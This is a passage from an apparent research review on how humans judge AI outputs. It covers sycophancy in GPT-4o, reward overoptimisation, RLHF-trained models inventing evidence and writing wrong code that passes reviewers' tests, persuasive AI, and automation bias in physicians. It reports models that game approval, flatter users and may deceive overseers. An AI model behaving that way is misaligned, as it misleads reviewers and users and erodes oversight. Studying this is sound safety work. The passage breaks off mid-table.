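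Arena replied that the margins of error of those two scores overlap, so the difference is noise. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulation had suggested much larger gains, but they report its results inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 from ten in another. Arena also objected that they had chosen the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily.

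Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. This removes the advantage of luck but not the advantage of a style that voters like, because the new voters will probably like it too.

According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the site has also used reward models based on users' votes to rank models since July 2026. Any preference for long answers in those votes could affect a model's rank before anyone has voted on that model.

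### Agreeing with the user: GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. It believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

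OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good before the update's release, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small number of users (an A/B test). Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

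By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had enough evidence to reverse the decision. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Such feedback can mislead because someone may enjoy hearing that it is brave to quit their job but feel differently three months later.

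OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a release even if the A/B tests looked good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

The episode is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because OpenAI made several changes in the same update and gave no figure for how much more often users approve of answers that agree with them. Researchers could measure this by having people with opposite opinions ask the same question. If a chatbot tells each of two flatmates that the other should do the washing-up, both may give it a thumbs-up, in which case at least one has approved a wrong answer.

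### Is style part of quality?

People who vote for a clear, friendly answer may have good reason to. A numbered recipe is easier to follow while cooking than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may include a step the reader needs. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates that improvements in models' intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain in welfare, and 71% for coding. Style may account for some of the remainder, but other factors may also contribute.

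Style is a large part of quality when readers can see everything that matters to them. For example, an AI-written wedding toast is funny if the guests laugh. Someone choosing a chatbot for toasts and thank-you notes may learn more from the leaderboard without the style adjustment, which removes some of what they want.

Good formatting can win readers' votes for an answer even when its value depends on something they haven't checked, such as the dose of a medicine or whether a court case exists. Most of these readers would want to take their vote back if they learned that the dose was wrong, so they didn't prefer style to accuracy but were unaware that they were choosing between them.

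Surge AI argues that pleasant answers constantly win votes on the leaderboard despite their errors. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, in one case because the winning answer had invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. The company sells human feedback to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, and it used its own verdicts as the reference answers. The 52% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often voters are wrong, but the invented line shows how a pleasant answer can hide an error.

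Adjusting for style only estimates how people would have voted if the answers had been equally long and similarly formatted. It does not catch factual errors, because still nobody checks the dose or looks up the court case. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the formula also did not measure how confident an answer sounded, even though confident wording seemed to hide errors in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

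For factual work, it is safer to ask about correctness separately and give the reviewer enough time to look things up. Even then, a reviewer's opinion of the whole answer may affect their view of the facts, as it did when the crowd workers rated the irrelevant answers. One person could instead rate the answer as written while another checks a plain list of its claims.

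## What happens when models are trained for human approval

Reviewers who miss errors in confident answers do limited damage if such errors are rare, but training for approval can make them more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a model to produce more of whatever reviewers tend to approve, including any traits that help wrong answers get past them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody tries to maximise it.

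### Choosing the highest verdict

Suppose every verdict is the true quality of the output plus an error by the reviewer:

verdict = quality + error

Let quality and error be independent, let both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and let the errors average zero. An output can then get a very high verdict because it is very good, because the reviewer was very generous, or through some of each. Anyone who picks the highest verdicts therefore selects for both quality and error. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that on average

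real share of the gain = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose a shop owner has an AI system write 100 product descriptions. Their quality averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, and the reviewer's errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the reviewer's 100 scores will be about 8.5 on average, which is 3.5 points above the mean. Because the two variances are equal, on average half of that difference comes from quality and half from reviewer error, so the top-scoring description's true quality is about 6.8. With 10,000 descriptions, the top score would rise to about 10.4 and that description's quality to about 7.7. The shop owner would get a better description, but its score would overstate its quality by 2.7 points instead of 1.8.

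A second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would give the top-rated of the 100 outputs about 6.8 on average, showing that the first reviewer had scored it too high. But one who shared the first reviewer's preference for cheerful adjectives would overrate it too.

### When quality starts to fall

In this simple model, stronger selection always improves quality, though by less than the verdicts suggest. Gao and colleagues found that quality can also fall. They let one reward model stand in for human reviewers and treated its scores as the truth. They trained other reward models to imitate it, typically on 90,000 comparisons, and then optimised language models against the imitations. The true score rose, peaked and then fell while the imitation's score kept rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this last phase overoptimisation.

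Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to give long answers high scores, and the language model would keep adding words even when they no longer helped. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where models gave very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

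More verdicts help with this problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and above that number, more comparisons raised the true score. Developers can also collect new verdicts on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that this delays the decline but does not reduce the loss from random errors.

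However, the stand-in reviewer in this experiment was right by definition. When the reviewers are people, new verdicts help only if those people can see what is wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out reviewers' mistakes, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### An experiment with human reviewers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for human approval makes people worse at spotting its wrong answers. They used two tasks for which they could establish the correct answers independently.

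The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The reference answers came from three to five people with no time limit. The programming task came from APPS, a set of coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the official unit tests (34 per problem on average), which run it on sample inputs and check the results.

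The models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier experiment, and a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers simulated a reviewer that approved any program that passed the two easiest official tests. They based this rule on a pilot in which reviewers had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

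Thirty-five people, most of them self-described teachers, writers, editors or students, reviewed the reading answers. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students reviewed the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in a trial, for example by agreeing blindly with the model or submitting answers that looked like ChatGPT's.

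Reviewers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. A correct verdict on a reading answer earned $3, and any other verdict earned $1.50. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a confident mistake to $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence. Reviewers did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice. Each task used 250 questions.

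| | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

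Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers, depending on the case, made more errors after the model's training than before, so a few gullible reviewers do not explain the result. The reviewers also put in no less effort. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for answers from both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540).

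### How the wrong answers got past people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. For a question about open-access journals, the trained version made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a reviewer cited them as a reason to agree. The trained version also picked out genuine fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent too, whereas the earlier version might start by defending answer A and finish by defending answer B.

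The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, even though the model had never seen them. The earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the earlier model's program failed the reviewer's tests.

The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on their tests. Obvious mistakes also became rarer. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. Reviewers quickly noticed that the earlier model's program could look for a customer in front of the first one. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no obvious mistake and passed all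 five of the reviewer's tests.

To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues retrained the models and rewarded only answers that were actually correct. Reviewers then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than before. On the reading task, this training did not improve the models' arguments, and reviewers often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving. On the programming task, reviewers' confidence became a better guide to whether their judgments were right. These results suggest that the models had learned to get wrong answers approved because of the imperfect reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

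### The effect on approved work

If reviewers see 1,000 answers, half of them right, and approve 90% of the right ones, they approve 450 right answers. With a false positive rate of 41%, they also approve 205 wrong ones, so about 69% of the approved answers are right. If the false positive rate rises to 65%, they approve 325 wrong answers, and the share of approved answers that are right falls to 58%.

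Total approvals rise from 655 to 775. A developer who tracks only approval will see a 12-percentage-point improvement, even though all 120 additional approvals are mistakes.

The assumption that reviewers approve 90% of right answers is generous. They would then misjudge about 26% of answers before training, but in the experiment they misjudged 42.9%. They must have rejected many right answers too, so the approved work was probably worse than in this example.

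### Would more time have helped?

Most people take about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but reviewers had three minutes. With an hour, they would probably have noticed that some quotations were not in the passage. Under the test for telling the four limits apart, some of these mistakes would therefore count as cost problems.

But the time limit was the same before and after training, so it alone cannot explain why the false positive rate rose. Many real reviewers are also in a hurry. Wen and colleagues point out that crowdsourced votes often come from anonymous users who spend a minute or less on each. They did not test longer limits or more skilled reviewers, so it is unclear how much either would reduce the increase.

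The simulated reviewer in the programming task is a smaller concern. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with those of real reviewers, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one real reviewer and another. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the reviewers' verdicts. The simulation was used only for training, and real people gave the verdicts in the results. However, it did not assess readability, so training did not reward clear code. A human reviewer might have penalised the tangled logic.

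### Was the training realistic?

The most serious criticism is about what the models could see during training. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not check an argument against it and could only score how convincing the argument seemed. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the main text does not discuss the omission. The language model received only the beginning of each passage, about 480 tokens. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess these extracts, it judged that 86% to 89% of them did not contain enough information to answer the questions. Training under these conditions can teach a model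 to argue convincingly, but not to answer correctly very often. In the reruns by Chandna and colleagues, the trained models gave the same letter as their answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the general reward model. To fit the story in, they switched to Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

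This is strong evidence that the missing text held back correctness. It is weaker evidence about whether the model misleads reviewers, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human reviews. Nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining wrong answers had become more convincing. Even if they had, the approved answers could still be more accurate overall. If 72% of answers were right, and reviewers approved 90% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, about 78% of the approved answers would be right, compared with 69% in the earlier example before training.

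Their explanation is also incomplete, because they attribute the conflict between reward and accuracy entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again and kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the original result, so it is doubtful that the same thing would happen with other models.

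For the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training. The criticism therefore weakens the programming result less than the reading result, although the programming study had only ten reviewers and the rise in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

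In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen and colleagues say that they gave the reward model flaws on purpose. They hid the article from it to imitate real reviewers, who cannot check a long article for every answer. They add that many companies shorten texts in training because they lack the computing power to process long ones. But even a hurried reviewer can look up a suspicious quotation, which a reward model cannot do without the passage. The original paper also said that its setup followed "standard, innocuous practices", which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate handicap of this size.

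The experiment shows that training on rewards assigned without a way to check the facts can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing, but it is a poor guide to the size the effect would have in well-run commercial training. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that production systems have already shown the problem, though with feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

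### Larger models and real users

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using its users' reactions. People can attach a heart emoji to replies from the Meta AI chatbot, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train Llama. It compared versions trained with no, moderate and strong emphasis on hearts, testing each on at least a million prompts from real users.

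| Emphasis on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Strong | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of a useful signal producing unwanted behavior. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to get one. The model learned to say goodbye more often, sometimes even in reply to a greeting. With the strong emphasis, it could keep saying goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear.

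Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained for hearts, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The reward model was an excellent measure of what users liked in ordinary replies, but nobody could have told from that record which shortcuts a model would learn when trained to raise the score.

Answers did not get longer in this experiment, so length did not cause the extra hearts. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may well have preferred the new tone. The fall in helpfulness was measured only by another reward model, which was trained on paid annotators' judgments. User approval of a large commercial model therefore rose while another measure of quality fell. Meta's results do not show that users believed more false answers, although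 the researchers noticed that the hearts model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is similar evidence from another company. OpenAI thought that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes may have made the model sycophantic. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the problem.

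*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured how often wrong answers won approval, using model judges in place of people. Researchers rewarded a model only when all three judges on a panel approved its answer. After training, the panel approved 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%, while its true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge that had played no part in training approved 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. Adding judges to the panel did not prevent this, because the model found arguments that persuaded all of them.

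A judge did better when it had to work out its own answer before giving a verdict, approving only 1.2% of wrong answers in a check of 128 questions. The experiment does not show that people would improve as much, and the method works only on problems the judge can solve.

Such mistakes matter more in training than in ordinary use, because approving one wrong answer makes the model more likely to give similar ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined 20 combinations of models and review formats. In 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. Training on these verdicts would reward many wrong answers even if the judges were right most of the time.

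### Misleading output without intent

A model can mislead people without intending to or knowing that its answers are wrong. Suppose it produces thousands of arguments for wrong answers, some with invented quotations and some without. If reviewers approve the ones with quotations more often, training on their approval makes invented quotations more common.

To intend deception, the model would have to represent the answer as false and argue for it because the argument would convince the reviewer that it was true. The experiment by Wen and colleagues offers little evidence of this. For most of the reading questions, the model apparently lacked the text it needed to work out the right answer, so it can hardly have been hiding that answer from reviewers.

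Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", meaning unintended by the developers. They disagree with Chandna and colleagues about whether the developers' setup pushed the model towards misleading arguments so strongly that the result hardly counts as an accident. Neither group claims to have shown what the model intended.

Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as a detector for deliberately harmful behaviour. A probe could almost perfectly identify the flawed code written by a "sleeper agent", a model that earlier researchers had trained to write such code when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. A similar probe did little better than chance on the wrong programs from the RLHF-trained model. That model may have had no internal sign of bad intent, or it may have had one that the probe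 wasn't suited to detect, so the result does not rule out intent.

A more direct test would be to ask the model the same question in settings where a persuasive wrong answer earns no reward. If it reliably gives the right answer there and argues for the wrong one only when a reviewer is unlikely to check, ignorance is not a good explanation for the wrong answers. Gao and colleagues did not think the models in their 2022 experiments could actively manipulate a reward model, but they expected that later systems might be able to, and warned that the patterns they had measured might then no longer hold.

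If misleading answers are only a by-product of training for approval, developers should be able to make them rarer by using a reward that tracks correctness, as Wen and colleagues did. But a model that deceives on purpose could answer honestly whenever it expected a check, so good results on checked questions would be weak evidence about its other answers.

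## Persuasion and deference when the AI can argue back

A bookkeeper who doubts that an AI system was right to record a new van as an expense can ask it why it did so. The system may admit a mistake or defend the entry with arguments the bookkeeper has never heard. The bookkeeper's verdict then depends on the conversation as well as on the entry.

### Persuasion, deception and deference

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes persuasion as communication that shapes, reinforces or changes people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Deception is communication intended to make someone believe something false. Deference means accepting an answer because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. A related idea is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information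 that contradicts it, which *Augmentation or erosion?* traces to research on aviation.

The van could lead to any of these:

- The system cites a tax rule that lets small firms deduct the full price of a van. The rule exists and applies, so the bookkeeper approves the entry. This is persuasion without deception, and the verdict has improved.
- The system cites a rule that does not exist, and the bookkeeper believes it. This is also persuasion, but it is deception only if the system produced the rule in order to create a false belief.
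- The bookkeeper approves the entry unread because the last fifty were fine. This is deference. No argument reached the bookkeeper, so none can have been persuasive, and the entry may still be right.

The bookkeeper may feel as well informed after hearing an invented rule as after hearing a real one. If false arguments persuade about as well as true ones, approval after a conversation is weak evidence that the output is correct.

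### AI systems against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated the policy again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

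The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI systems' lead over ordinary online workers was 8.2 points.

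Forty-three of the debaters then returned for coaching. They could practise against the AI, reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points. (The 4.6 comes from an estimate that pools three experiments. Within each experiment, the gap fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.)

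The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 professional fundraisers from a company that had collected money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. So the AI's advantage extends beyond rating scales to real donations, although people may be harder to persuade when more than £1 is at stake.

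Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and an effect on new donations was no longer detectable. This fading does little to help reviewers, because they usually give a verdict soon after reading the arguments, and the work may go out the same day.

### More claims than a reviewer can check?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how quickly it produces text, which lets it include more facts and reasons. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no significant advantage over people.

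The experiment varied speed and length together and did not directly vary the number of claims, so the role of claims is less certain than the role of throughput. Hackenburg and colleagues cannot tell why more claims would persuade. Each claim may add a little to the overall effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

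Liu, Salvi and colleagues had suggested a different reason, that language models express more conviction than people do. But in the newer experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its advantage. A confident tone may still hide errors from reviewers, as it seemed to with crowd workers, even if it did not give the AI its advantage over debaters.

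An AI system may also supply more claims than a reviewer has time to check, though these experiments didn't test this because nobody in them had the job of checking. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a reviewer who does nothing else has 23 seconds for each. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking them all takes 74 minutes. A reviewer with a free afternoon could do that, and one who knows the subject could skip most of the lookups.

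People apparently did not filter out false claims, though it is unclear whether they couldn't or simply didn't try. The researchers used an automated system to extract the persuaders' claims and check them against the web. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

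### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A medical case usually has a right answer, so researchers can tell whether advice made a doctor's judgement better or worse. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

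Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The 76.1% figure includes three cases in which the advice was untouched. If physicians in the flawed-advice group did as well on those three as the error-free group did, they got only about 62% of the other three right. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, notes that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

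The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that did include such a group, in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. GPT-4's advice contained only the mistakes it made naturally. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. A diagnosis alone or a list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear improvement.

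When the advice was wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave the wrong one at the top of it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The list seems to have discouraged doubt, although showing alternatives might have been expected to encourage it. However, the two groups did not face the same errors, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases in the list format and its diagnosis was wrong in four in the step-by-step format. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the AI's advice.

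Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, followed individual decisions. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%:

| | Right after seeing the AI's answer | Wrong after seeing it |
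|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

The AI therefore helped far more often than it harmed. But in the 48 decisions where a physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the AI's sources supported its answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

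Physicians in the second group had looked at the evidence and found a wrong answer persuasive because a source seemed to support it, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. The numbers are small, though, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer plausible may have been more likely to read a source as supporting it.

### Do training and warnings help?

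All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The planted errors still lowered their scores. Training may have reduced this effect, but only a comparison with untrained physicians could show that.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific warning in a later trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green accuracy rating averaged from three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

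The physicians received both signals together, so the trial does not show which one helped. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have helped, because it suggested which answers to check. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes gives a reviewer no reason to doubt one answer more than another. However, if the three models share a mistake with the model that gave the advice, the rating may be green when the advice is wrong.

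### Talking people out of a right answer

Both persuasion and deference can make someone give up a correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) partly separated the two. In one of their four preregistered experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, logic, probability and facts. For each student, the researchers then picked the correct answer given with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had GPT-4.5 argue for the wrong option.

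Some students could talk with the model for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line message stating that the wrong option was correct. The message changed 17% of the students' answers, and the conversation changed 42%. The message gave no argument, so the 17% roughly measures deference, and the extra 25 points roughly measure what the conversation added.

Each student had already discussed four other questions, on which the AI had been either always right or always wrong. Some students learned the correct answer after each question. Among students who got this feedback and had conversations with the AI, the always-right AI persuaded 67% and the always-wrong AI persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded 48% and the always-right AI 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The instructions in the first two experiments had warned students that the adviser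 might not always be correct and told them to think critically, but this did not stop students without feedback from following an adviser that had been wrong every time.

True arguments did have an advantage when students knew something about the subject. In the first conversation of those two experiments, which usually concerned a question the student felt sure about, the AI persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. There was no clear difference on the questions students were least sure about. This suggests that reviewers near the edge of their competence, who have the most reason to ask the AI for an explanation, may be the least able to tell a good one from a bad one.

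Paying people to be right does not remove the problem either. In the experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that their partner might not be helpful. They chose the option that Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 88.6% of the time when that option was correct and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For paid human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These percentages overstate the persuasion because some quiz takers would have chosen those options anyway, but misleading arguments from the AI did lower accuracy compared with taking the quiz alone.

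### How much of this applies to review?

The debating experiments are large, but they are the weakest guide to review. No correct answer exists for whether a policy deserves 60 points or 73, so a change of opinion may be an improvement. The participants were also not looking for errors, and a reviewer who expects to find some will probably read more sceptically. The finding that AI argues better than a champion debater matters little for review, because the relevant comparison is between hearing the AI's arguments and not hearing them.

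The medical studies are closer to reviewing AI outputs, because they have right answers and participants with relevant expertise. But the physicians were solving cases with help rather than inspecting finished work, and in two trials the researchers had planted errors in the advice. Similarly, Jones and colleagues instructed their model to persuade and allowed it to invent facts. These experiments show what wrong advice can do, but not how often a reviewer will encounter it.

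A reviewer can also refuse to talk to the system. The bookkeeper could ignore the system's explanation and look up the tax rule. This protects against a persuasive exchange, but not against arguments already in the output. The reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues never talked to the model, and its written arguments still misled them. Refusing also has a drawback, because a single question may reveal that the system misread the invoice.

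### What an experiment on reviewers would measure

A direct test would give reviewers finished work to check, some of it right and some wrong, with reference answers that the researchers had established independently. It would randomly assign reviewers to see the work alone, to see it with a bare assurance that it is correct, or to question the model that produced it. Suppose the results were as follows:

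| | Wrong work approved | Right work approved |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 30% | 80% |
| With a bare assurance | 35% | 85% |
| With a conversation | 50% | 95% |

In this invented example, deference adds 5 points to the false positive rate and the conversation adds another 15. But reviewers who converse with the AI also approve more of the correct work. If 20 of every 100 pieces are wrong, reviewers who see the work alone make 22 mistakes, approving 6 wrong pieces and rejecting 16 correct ones. Those who converse make 14, approving 10 wrong pieces and rejecting 4 correct ones. A study that reported only overall accuracy would make conversation look helpful, even though the extra approvals of wrong work could do serious harm if the work were a set of drug doses.

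The researchers would also need to record each reviewer's time and confidence, let reviewers look things up, and include experts. Comparing a model that only explains its work with one instructed to get its work approved would show how much of the effect depends on the model's aim. Reviewers may be unable to tell whether a model is mistaken or trying to mislead them. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students whose adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions thought it about equally likely that the adviser was mistaken and that it had been told to mislead them.

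No published experiment appears to combine all of this. Jones and colleagues come closest. They used reference answers, recorded verdicts before and after, and compared conversation with a bare statement, but their participants were students answering short puzzles who could not look anything up. *LLM Wardens* (2026) studies people making decisions with an AI system that has a hidden goal, while a second model watches the conversation and can warn them privately. That is closer to a reviewer facing a model with an interest in the verdict, but the people are using the AI's help, not checking its finished work.

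## Is checking easier than doing?

A bookkeeper who ignores an AI system's arguments and spends all day on one entry can still get it wrong, because tax rules are hard. Reviewers will meet this problem more often as AI systems take on work that few people can do. Developers nevertheless plan to have people supervise such systems, on roughly this argument:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
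2. People can therefore judge work that they could not do themselves.
3. Where one person fails, several careful experts can settle the matter.

People can judge some work that they couldn't do themselves. A football fan who has never scored a goal can see when a striker misses. Anyone who scores a benchmark using expert-written reference answers is trusting experts to decide which answers are right.

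### Where the argument comes from

The comparison between checking and doing comes from the theory of computation. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

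Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, used these classes as an analogy for human supervision:

| The reviewer's job | In symbols | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | H(q) | P |
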